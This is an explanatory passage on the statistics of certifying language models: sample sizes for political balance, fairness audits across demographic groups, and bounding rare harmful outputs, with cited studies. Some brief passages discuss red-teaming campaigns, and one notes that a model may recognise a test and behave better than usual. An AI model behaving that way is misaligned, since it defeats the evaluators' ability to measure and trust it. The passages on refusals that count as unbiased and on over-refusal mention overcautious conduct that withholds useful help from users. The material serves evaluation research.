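Estimating one share to within 5 points takes at most about 384 independent answers. Ten intervals that all hold at once in 95% of repeated samples need more. If each interval gets a tenth of the 5% error rate, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.81 and the sample rises to 788. This is more than necessary, because ten shares cannot all be near 50%. The worst case is three values with a third of the answers each, which gives

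n = 2.394² × (1/3 × 2/3) / E²

where 2.394 is the figure for three intervals that divide the 5% between them. That is 510 answers for a margin of 5 points and 1,416 for a margin of 3, however many values there are.

Small errors in every share can still add up. If five shares are 5 points too high and the other five are 5 points too low, a quarter of the answers are in the wrong place. The total variation distance measures this:

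TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in the two distributions. With k values and n independent answers, the distance between the sample and the model's true distribution is, in at least 95% of repeated samples, no more than

( ½√(k − 1) + 1.22 ) / √n

The first term in the brackets limits the average error, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. For ten values, the limit on the error is 2.72/√n. Reducing it to 10 points takes 742 answers, and reducing it to 5 points takes 2,968. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any distribution. If all ten values were equally common, about 1,200 answers would be enough for 5 points.

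If the tolerance is 10 points, a tester with 2,968 answers can certify the model when the observed distance from the survey is at most 5 points. A model that matches the survey exactly would pass at least 95% of the time. Small samples make such a model look unrepresentative. For example, if the survey found all ten values equally common, a sample of 100 answers from a model that matched it exactly would be about 12 points away from the survey on average.

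The survey has sampling error too. By the same formula, the results of a random survey of 1,000 people could be up to 8.6 points from the population's true distribution. This error would use up most of the 10-point tolerance, and collecting more answers from the model cannot reduce it.

To test the claim that a model matches the population on each survey question, the tester has to generate many answers to the same question, because one answer gives almost no information about the spread. Lowering the limit to 10 points takes 437 answers for a question with four options, or 27,094 for a questionnaire of 62 such questions.

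### Languages, personas and repeated runs

A model's measured position can depend on the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, the averages were:

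| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those pairs were so close that their order could change on a rerun.

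Random variation in the responses does not explain the larger shifts. GPT-4o scored 2.4 points lower on the social axis in French than in English, and this difference had a standard deviation of only 0.27 across the four runs. The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questionnaire's statements, the interval for the same shift ran from −4.2 to −0.9, and more runs would not narrow it.

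Part of the effect comes from the wording of each translation. With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts kept their direction and remained clear. Paraphrasing the statements had a bigger effect, reducing GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and Spanish from 2.1 points to almost zero. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting advice websites and found very few significant differences across five European languages. The size of the language effect evidently depends on the questionnaire and the models, so a developer cannot assume that a result in English holds in other languages. Claiming balance in each of ten languages requires as many answers as claiming balance on each of ten topics.

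Personas, which are instructions to answer as a certain kind of person, also change the results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no clear language shift in Qwen-2.5 in the standard test, but they found clear shifts under four of five personas, each a supporter of a different Argentine political movement. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models with no persona and with five personas, using 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each condition. Larger models' positions generally moved further apart under different personas, but most models did not move in the intended direction on the social axis when told to be authoritarian and left-wing. When told to be centrist, they answered much as they did with no persona.

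The answer format alone can make a model appear to lean politically. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree" in the usual order, scores +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. They vary the order and labels of the options so that this bias averages out. A tester who keeps the order fixed could mistake the bias for a political position.

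## Comparing demographic groups and their subgroups

Demographic parity means that an outcome is equally common in every demographic group. Suppose a chatbot screens job applications and recommends 20% of the women and 25% of the men for interview. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 5 percentage points. The demographic parity ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.80.

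Neither figure depends on whether the applicants were suitable, so the tester needs only the recommendations and each applicant's group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, point out that parity therefore takes fewer people to test than measures based on correct answers. In their example of a model that predicts income, comparing the share of high earners that the model identifies in each group took about 1.6 times as many people as testing parity.

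### The sample for two groups

Their formula for the total sample allows for groups of different sizes:

N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/f + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − f) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where f is the share of the sample that comes from group 1. For rates of 20% and 25%, an error rate of 5%, 80% power and an even split,

N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.16/0.5 + 0.1875/0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 2,182

or 1,091 independent observations per group. The best split takes more from the group whose outcomes vary more, as in Neyman allocation. Here that means 48% women and 52% men, which saves only three observations.

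This test is designed to detect unfairness, so it suits an outside auditor. Singh and colleagues note that a developer may prefer to swap the hypotheses, as in an equivalence test. If both true rates are 20% and the tolerance is 5 points, the equivalence test needs about 1,096 observations per group, about the same as the first test. Both figures assume that the tester analyses the results only once. Repeated checks require a sequential test.

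Errors in recording people's groups make a model look fairer than it is. If a tester records 10% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women, in samples of equal size, a true gap of 5 points between the groups appears as 4.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate (quoted in Yan and Zhang, 2022, *Active Fairness Auditing*). A chatbot that recommends 20% of women and 25% of men is exactly at this limit.

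A small parity gap is a stronger requirement than the four-fifths rule, as Yan and Zhang suggest, but only for common outcomes. If the chatbot recommended 1% of women and 2% of men, the gap would be only 1 percentage point, but the ratio would be 0.50, below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

In a small sample, one recommendation can decide the result. If the chatbot recommends 8 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men, the ratio is 0.80, the lowest that passes. With 7 women instead of 8, the ratio is 0.70 and the chatbot fails. A model with a true rate of 20% in both groups fails by chance about 42% of the time with 100 applications per group, 8% with 500 and 1% with 1,000. A model with true rates of 15% and 20%, a ratio of 0.75, should fail but passes about 38% of the time with 100 applications per group.

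To certify that the true ratio is at least 0.80, the tester has to reject the hypothesis that it is lower. For a model with equal true rates and 80% power, the approximate sample depends heavily on how common the outcome is:

| True selection rate in both groups | Observations per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 350 |
| 20% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 17,200 |

### When one group is small

Suppose the tester draws applications at random and wants to compare two ethnic groups that each submit 2% of them. Getting 1,091 from each takes 1,091/0.02, or about 54,550 applications, most of which come from people in neither group.

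Comparing one small group with everyone else takes somewhat fewer applications, because everyone else's rate can be estimated almost exactly from their much larger sample. If the small group's rate is 20% and everyone else's is 25%, the formula with f = 0.02 gives a total of about 25,700 applications, because only 2% of them come from the small group and the comparison needs 514 from that group.

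Oversampling the small group avoids this problem. The tester draws 1,091 applications from the small group and 1,091 from everyone else, 2,182 in all. The tester can compare the two groups' rates directly, but has to weight them by the groups' true shares to estimate the overall rate, as in any stratified sample. The weighted rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. A tester who also needs a precise overall rate can add applications from the large group.

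### Eight groups and 28 pairs

Eight groups form 28 pairs. If all eight have the same true rate and the tester compares every pair at the 5% level, at least one pair will appear to differ about half the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the error rate by the number of tests. Each pair is then tested at 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, which raises the 1.960 in the formula to 3.124 and the required sample from 1,091 to 2,186 per group.

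The correction is for detecting differences. Certifying that all pairs are within the tolerance doesn't require a stricter error rate, but it does require a larger sample to keep the power at 80%, as with certifying political balance on every topic.

The definition of a violation matters as much as the correction. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses the largest difference between any two groups, while *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest difference between a group and the average. Two groups can be 10 points apart even if every group is within 5 points of the average.

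A developer might instead set a floor for the worst group, such as a selection rate of at least 15%. Checking this takes a smaller sample, but passing is weak evidence of equality, because a model that selects 16% of one group and 60% of another could meet the floor.

The table compares these options at 80% power. The rows on detecting differences assume that one group has a rate of 25% and the others 20%. The rows on certification assume that all eight groups have a rate of 20%.

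| What the tester wants to show | Per group | All eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance differs | 1,091 | – |
| At least one of the 28 pairs differs | 2,186 | 17,488 |
| At least one group differs from the other seven combined | 1,076 | 8,608 |
| All 28 pairs are within 5 points | about 2,190 | about 17,500 |
| Every group's rate is at least 15% | 734 | 5,872 |

### Intersections

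A model can treat women and men equally overall, and all ethnic groups equally overall, but still treat women from one ethnic group badly. To detect this, the tester has to examine combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, and adding disability as a yes-or-no attribute makes 80. At 1,091 observations each, 80 subgroups need 87,280 observations, before any correction for comparing their 3,160 pairs.

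Existing datasets usually fall far short of the sample sizes needed to compare subgroups. *KAISEN* (2026) audits clinical risk models on a benchmark with 78 subgroups. It estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in how often a model catches true cases takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median subgroup has 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. Small subgroups are less of a problem for chatbot testers than for hospitals because testers can write more prompts, though these may not resemble what members of the subgroup really ask.

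Some subgroups are too small for a test to detect any disparity, a problem that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls a resolution limit. Suppose a chatbot refuses half of all requests, and a subgroup sends four. The chatbot will refuse all four by chance 6.25% of the time, so even the worst possible result is not significant at the 5% level. In simulations from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved, and reporting its size and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

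Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the problem is not just a matter of finding a better test. With randomly drawn data and equally common groups, any reliable test for the largest gap needs a sample on the order of

number of groups / ε²

where ε is the gap to be detected. Since k yes-or-no attributes define 2ᵏ groups, each added attribute doubles the requirement.

They propose testing a weaker claim about the average gap among the worst-treated share of groups, such as the worst quarter. For a fixed ε and share, the required sample size grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups. If the tester can choose which groups to sample and take several observations from each, the sample size need not grow with the number of groups. However, it then grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so this method helps only when there are very many groups.

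The weaker claim can also hold when one group is treated badly. If the chatbot selects one of 64 equally common groups 20 percentage points less often than the rest, the average gap among the worst 16 groups is only about 1.5 points. The test is designed to distinguish a gap of ε from no gap, so it does not certify that a small, non-zero gap is within a tolerance.

### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

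Singh and colleagues leave open how to reduce samples by sharing information across groups. A hierarchical model is one way to do it. It assumes that the subgroups' true rates vary around a common average and pulls each observed rate towards that average. In a simple version, the weight on the subgroup's own rate is

weight = G / (G + V/n)

where G is the variance of the true rates between subgroups, V is the variance of a single observation and n is the subgroup's sample. The rest of the weight goes to the common average.

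Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests on average, and the true refusal rates of subgroups have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In one subgroup, it refuses 12 of 30 requests. With G = 0.0025 and V = 0.16, the weight on that subgroup's data is 0.32, so the estimate falls from 40% to about 26%. With 300 requests, the weight would be 0.82, and the estimate would stay close to the subgroup's observed refusal rate.

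This usually reduces the error, because an extreme rate in a small sample is often partly luck. But it can hide the subgroup that the tester most needs to find. The hierarchical model's 95% interval for the subgroup runs from about 18% to 34%, whereas the Wilson interval from the subgroup's own data runs from 25% to 58%. If the true rate is 40%, the narrower hierarchical interval excludes it. More elaborate models predict each subgroup's rate from its sex, ethnicity and age separately, so they can miss a disadvantage that arises only when these characteristics are combined.

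Hierarchical estimates are therefore better for choosing which subgroups to test than for certifying them. A tester can use the estimates to pick out suspicious subgroups, then test each one directly on a new sample. A small subgroup whose estimate looks normal may still need its own sample, since the estimate may mostly reflect data from the other subgroups.

### Changing only the name

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that differ only in a name or another group marker, such as the same job application from "Emma" and from "James". Everything else about the application cancels out of the comparison.

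Suppose both versions have a 20% selection rate and the chatbot's recommendation differs in 15% of pairs, half in each direction. Scoring each pair +1, 0 or −1 gives a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for the difference between two independent observations. Certifying a gap of less than 5 points then takes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 514

pairs, or 1,028 responses, instead of the 2,192 that independent samples require. Averaging several generations for each version can reduce the number of pairs further.

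When swapping a group marker in a prompt changes a model's answer, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

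They applied this comparison to an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, and all 5 were for a change to more colourful language. None of the 60 tests of changes to gender was significant. They acknowledge that the small dataset limits the power of these tests, so the result does not certify that the models treat men and women equally. Repeating the same prompts to measure randomness in the answers was not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded this randomness did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

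The paraphrase comparison matters most for the share of changed answers, which counts changes in both directions, while opposite changes cancel in the parity gap. Yang and colleagues found a clear bias when they asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. The share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because most of the shifts were too small to change the answer. The model's answer probabilities revealed the bias much more clearly, but some companies do not provide them, and the method does not suit open-ended answers.

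The tester should also use many names per group. With only "Emma" and "James", the tester could send thousands of applications and measure the difference between those two names precisely, but still not know whether other women's and men's names differ in the same way.

Even a perfect set of counterfactual pairs tests for something narrower than demographic parity, because real groups differ in more than their names. Suppose the chatbot recommends 40% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 10% of those with a career break, regardless of the applicant's name. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, the chatbot recommends 31% of women and 37% of men. The pairs would show no gap, but a sample of real applications would show a gap of 6 percentage points. Pairs that change only a name also miss differences in dialect, language and the kinds of questions people ask. A developer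 who claims parity among actual users therefore needs a sample of real requests as well.

### A published certificate with 50 samples

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) put confidence bounds on how often a model's answers to counterfactual prompts are unbiased. One set of tests uses 250 unfinished sentences about professions, which the model completes once for a man and once for a woman. Another uses 48 stereotypes to compare the model's answers about Black and white people. For each sentence or stereotype, they draw 50 random prefixes, add each to both prompts, and have an automated detector decide whether the pair of answers is biased. They then use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate 95% confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased pair.

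With prefixes made of random tokens, the average bounds for GPT-4 were 92% to 100% on the professions and 93% to 100% on the stereotypes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had average bounds of 93% to 100% on both. Vicuna-13B, an open model, had 93% to 100% on the professions but only 71% to 92% on the stereotypes.

If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower bound is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%, the highest that 50 samples can give, so the certificate cannot rule out bias in 7% of pairs. Raising the bound to 99% takes 368 pairs, all unbiased. Each certificate also covers only one sentence or stereotype with random prefixes. The 250 profession sentences used 12,500 pairs per model. If a tester drew a new sentence for each of 12,500 pairs and found no bias, the lower bound on the average over all such sentences would be 99.97%, but this would not guarantee anything about a particular sentence.

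The detector agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases on the profession sentences, and the bounds do not account for its errors. Some models also scored well by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased but may not be useful. A follow-up paper, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), presents a programming language for describing a population of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. The Clopper-Pearson bounds are valid only if the samples are independent.

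### Choosing the queries

An auditor can choose each query based on the earlier answers instead of drawing requests at random. Yan and Zhang compare this approach with random sampling, which uses on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the parity gap to within ε. For an error of 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, before constant factors.

Choosing which inputs to query helps when the model is simple and the auditor knows its general form. Yan and Zhang study linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the d features follow a normal distribution in each group, the auditor needs roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε² queries, and no method can do substantially better. With 10 features and an error of 1 percentage point, that is about 10 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

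Yan and Zhang prove that random sampling is close to optimal in the worst case when the VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of the possible models, is much larger than 1/ε². A large language model is almost certainly that complex, so an auditor has no guarantee of needing substantially fewer queries than random sampling takes. They also show that an estimate can take far more queries if it must stay valid when the company changes its model after the audit.

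In practice, the savings can still be large. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small stand-in models to reproduce the answers collected so far. They find the stand-ins with the largest and smallest possible group difference, then query the audited model on the texts where these two disagree most. They measure the group difference in AUC (how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones) instead of demographic parity.

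| Model under test | Allowed average error | Chosen queries | Stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a classifier that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made very biased. For GPT-4.1-mini, chosen queries did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 to 120 queries. The table shows when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, but a real auditor could not observe this without knowing the true difference.

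Hartmann and colleagues warn that when the stand-in models differ in design from the model under test, the resulting intervals have no coverage guarantee. An auditor can use the method to find likely disparities with fewer samples, but certification still requires a random sample or another sampling design with known selection probabilities.

Ajarra and Basu extend the theory to more than two groups, using queries that compare members of different groups. Their lower bound on the number of queries grows with the complexity of the possible differences between groups, even when the auditor chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones.

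## Bounding a rare harmful behaviour by direct testing

To certify that a chatbot gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester can draw 29,956 requests at random, generate one answer to each, and certify the chatbot if none of the answers is harmful. The tester needs no theory of how the chatbot works. However, a single harmful answer fails the chatbot, and many chatbots whose rate of harmful answers is well below the limit will give one.

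### The zero-failure test

If a model's harm rate is p, the probability that n independent generations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To limit the chance of a wrong certificate to 5%, the tester sets p to the tolerance and solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A model with a rate above the tolerance passes even less often. A stricter error rate of 1% replaces 0.05 with 0.01.

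| Tolerance | Harmless generations for a 5% error rate | For a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each generation needs its own independently drawn prompt. If a new prompt costs $2 and a scored generation costs 1 cent, certifying a tolerance of 0.01% costs about $60,000. If the prompts instead come from a log of real requests and cost no more than a cent each, the total is at most about $600.

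For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Doctors use the same approximation to get an upper limit on p from n, and call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had it, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

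The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero events. With 30 observations it is 9.5%, while the rule of three gives 10%. With 520 observations the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. Some software reports the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead, which is about 3.7/n, or 0.71% for 520 observations. The one-sided limit is the right one for a certificate with a 5% error rate.

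### When some answers are harmful

A tester can also certify a model that gives a few harmful answers, if the sample is larger. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for k harmful answers in n is the rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

For rare behaviours, the solution depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of harmful answers from a model whose rate of harmful answers is exactly the tolerance.

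| Harmful answers allowed | n × tolerance | n for a 1% tolerance | n for a 0.01% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 773 | about 77,500 |

The same calculation gives a bound after any completed test of fixed size. One harmful answer in 520 raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

Before starting, the tester has to fix how many harmful answers the test allows. Suppose a zero-failure test of 29,956 generations produces one harmful answer, and the tester then extends the sample to 47,400 and allows one. A model exactly at the tolerance now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Starting again with a new sample raises that chance further, and a developer who allows up to five attempts at the zero-failure test will certify such a model 23% of the time.

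### How often a good model fails

Each test in the next table has a 5% chance of certifying a model whose rate of harmful behaviour is exactly at the tolerance, but the tests differ in how often they pass a model with a lower rate.

| Harmful answers allowed | True rate is half the tolerance | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
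| 3 | 46% | 87% | 99% |
| 12 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model with half the permitted harm rate fails the zero-failure test 78% of the time. A test that allows a few harmful answers in a larger sample passes such models more often, without making a wrong certificate more likely.

To choose how many harmful answers to allow, the tester needs a realistic guess at the model's true rate, perhaps from tests of an earlier version. The tester then picks the smallest number that gives the desired power, meaning the chance that the model passes. For 80% power, that is one harmful answer if the true rate is a tenth of the tolerance, three if it is a quarter, and twelve if it is half. At a tolerance of 0.01%, allowing twelve takes about 194,400 generations, 6.5 times as many as the zero-failure test. The zero-failure test has 80% power only if the true rate is less than about a thirteenth of the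 tolerance. A developer who can make the model much safer than the tolerance therefore needs fewer generations to certify it.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A confidence bound does not give the probability that a model is safe. Kaur approaches that question by comparing two hypotheses: that the model has an elevated harm rate p₁, or an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, is

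LR = [ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]ⁿ

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability that the worse model would give a clean result, divided by the probability that the better one would. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is the worse one by LR gives the odds after a clean result.

The zero-failure test shows why the second probability matters. A model whose failure rate equals the tolerance passes 5% of the time, and one with half that rate passes 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.22. After a pass, someone who began with even odds between the two should still assign an 18% chance to the worse model. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur finds a ratio of 0.77, so a pass lowers that probability only from 50% to 44%.

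How low the ratio has to be depends on what is at stake. Let L be the loss from deploying the worse model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying the better one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is the worse one. Deploying has the lower expected loss when O × LR is at most 1/L, so the threshold is

T = 1 / (L × O)

If a regulator considers a wrong deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is acceptable, T is 0.01. With p₀ at half of p₁, the test requires 915 harmless generations when p₁ is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. A regulator who starts with ten-to-one odds that the model is acceptable would need about half as many.

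Kaur then fixes the largest feasible number of trials, N, and solves for the lowest elevated rate at which a clean result can reach the threshold:

minimum rate ≈ −ln(T) / [ N × (1 − p₀/p₁) ]

With 100,000 trials and p₀ at half of p₁, the minimum p₁ is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000, if the threshold is 0.5, meaning the result only has to halve the odds. The regulator's threshold of 0.01 raises the minimum to about one in 10,900. Kaur argues that below the minimum, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

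A clean result can be at least as strong evidence as a harmful answer. The next table, converted from Kaur's figures, shows how much each result changes the odds for 520 prompts, again with p₀ at half of p₁.

| Elevated rate p₁ | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
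| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards elevated |

At a rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five harmful answers, so finding only one is still reassuring. At 0.01%, a clean result is almost certain under either hypothesis, so it provides very little evidence. One reproducible example is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot produce a certain output at all, but no number of harmless answers can prove it.

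### What eight public test suites can show

Kaur applied these calculations to eight suites. The bounds below assume that the prompts are independent and that none of them draws a failure.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 0.14% |

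Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a tolerance of 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The shortfall for rare harms, which Kaur puts at three orders of magnitude, depends on the tolerance. AdvBench would need 58 times as many prompts for a tolerance of 0.01% and 576 times as many for 0.001%.

Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite all eight suites in support of similar claims.

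### What the argument assumes

Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, because developers have published few. The conclusion that today's suites are large enough at 1% and too small at 0.01% does not depend on the exact figures. But Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the minimum rate. A tester who certifies against a fixed tolerance can partly avoid relying on assumed rates, since the 5% error rate holds whatever the model's true rate is and only the test's power depends on a guess about that rate.

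Kaur notes that also flagging borderline answers can lift a category above the minimum rate. This makes a clean result more informative about borderline answers, but it doesn't tighten the bound on seriously harmful ones. After 520 harmless generations, the upper limit is 0.57% for both kinds of answer.

The ceiling of 100,000 trials is set by budget rather than statistics. At a cent each, 100,000 scored generations cost $1,000, and Angell and colleagues generated more than three million, though from only 313 requests. Independent prompts that represent real use, and scoring accurate enough for a rare behaviour, are scarcer than generations. A developer with a large log of real requests could run a million trials and lower Kaur's minimum rate tenfold.

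A model can be much more likely to pass a zero-failure test when generations from the same prompt are positively correlated. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the tester uses 30 prompts with ten generations each, 300 in all. If the generations were independent, a model exactly at the tolerance would pass about 5% of the time. If the within-prompt correlation is 1/3, it passes about 30% of the time according to the beta-binomial model, which lets the elicitation probability vary between prompts. Putting the effective sample size of 75 into the zero-failure formula would give 47%. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model because the design effect, which is used to calculate the effective sample size, describes the variance of an average and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures.

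A conversation can count as one trial if the tester draws conversations independently. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines probability distributions over sequences of questions and checks whether any answer reveals a dangerous target, such as how to build a bomb. In one distribution, the questions move towards the target when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. Questions within a conversation depend on each other, but separate conversations are independent. A set of 100 questions allows up to ten billion five-question sequences, but the sample size needed for a given bound does not grow with that number. The paper's lower bounds on the probability of a catastrophic answer reached 70% for the worst model. Such bounds can show that a model is dangerous, but certifying safety requires a low upper bound.

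### Tests that separate safe from unsafe models

Kaur's formula also applies to red-teaming campaigns, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave. Here p₁ is the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and p₀ is the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, none producing the harmful behaviour, to provide the same evidence if the elevated rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%.

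A failed campaign can be weak evidence of safety even if the campaign usually succeeds against unsafe models. If it also succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row change the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign does.

These success rates are invented for illustration, and measuring real ones is expensive. The tester needs one reference model known to have the dangerous capability and another known to be acceptable. Suppose the campaign succeeds in nine of ten attempts against the first and one of ten against the second. The 95% lower bound on the first success rate is then 61%, and the 95% upper bound on the second is 39%. At those values, a failed campaign divides the odds that the tested model has the capability by 1.5 instead of 9. If that model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, even a factor of 1.5 could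 overstate the evidence.

A failed campaign helps to distinguish a model with a dangerous capability from one without it, but unlike a random sample of requests, it does not give an upper bound on how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. Other ways to reduce the number of samples needed, such as oversampling rare outputs or extrapolating from less rare ones, require their own assumptions.

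### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into the same limits long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They note that this target is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But showing by testing that software meets it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on a single copy.

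Testing can take too long even with many copies running at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. Stopping the test at the first failure would also leave large chances of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one.

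Developers who fix each fault as it appears still need a long test. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers worked this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most common faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A developer who retrains a chatbot after each harmful answer faces a similar problem and needs a fresh test of the final version.

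A tolerance of one harmful answer in 10,000 is loose by aviation standards. Suppose a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT did in mid-2025, were allowed at most one catastrophic answer a year on average. Certifying that by direct testing would take about 2.7 trillion generations, all harmless, which is about three years of the service's output.

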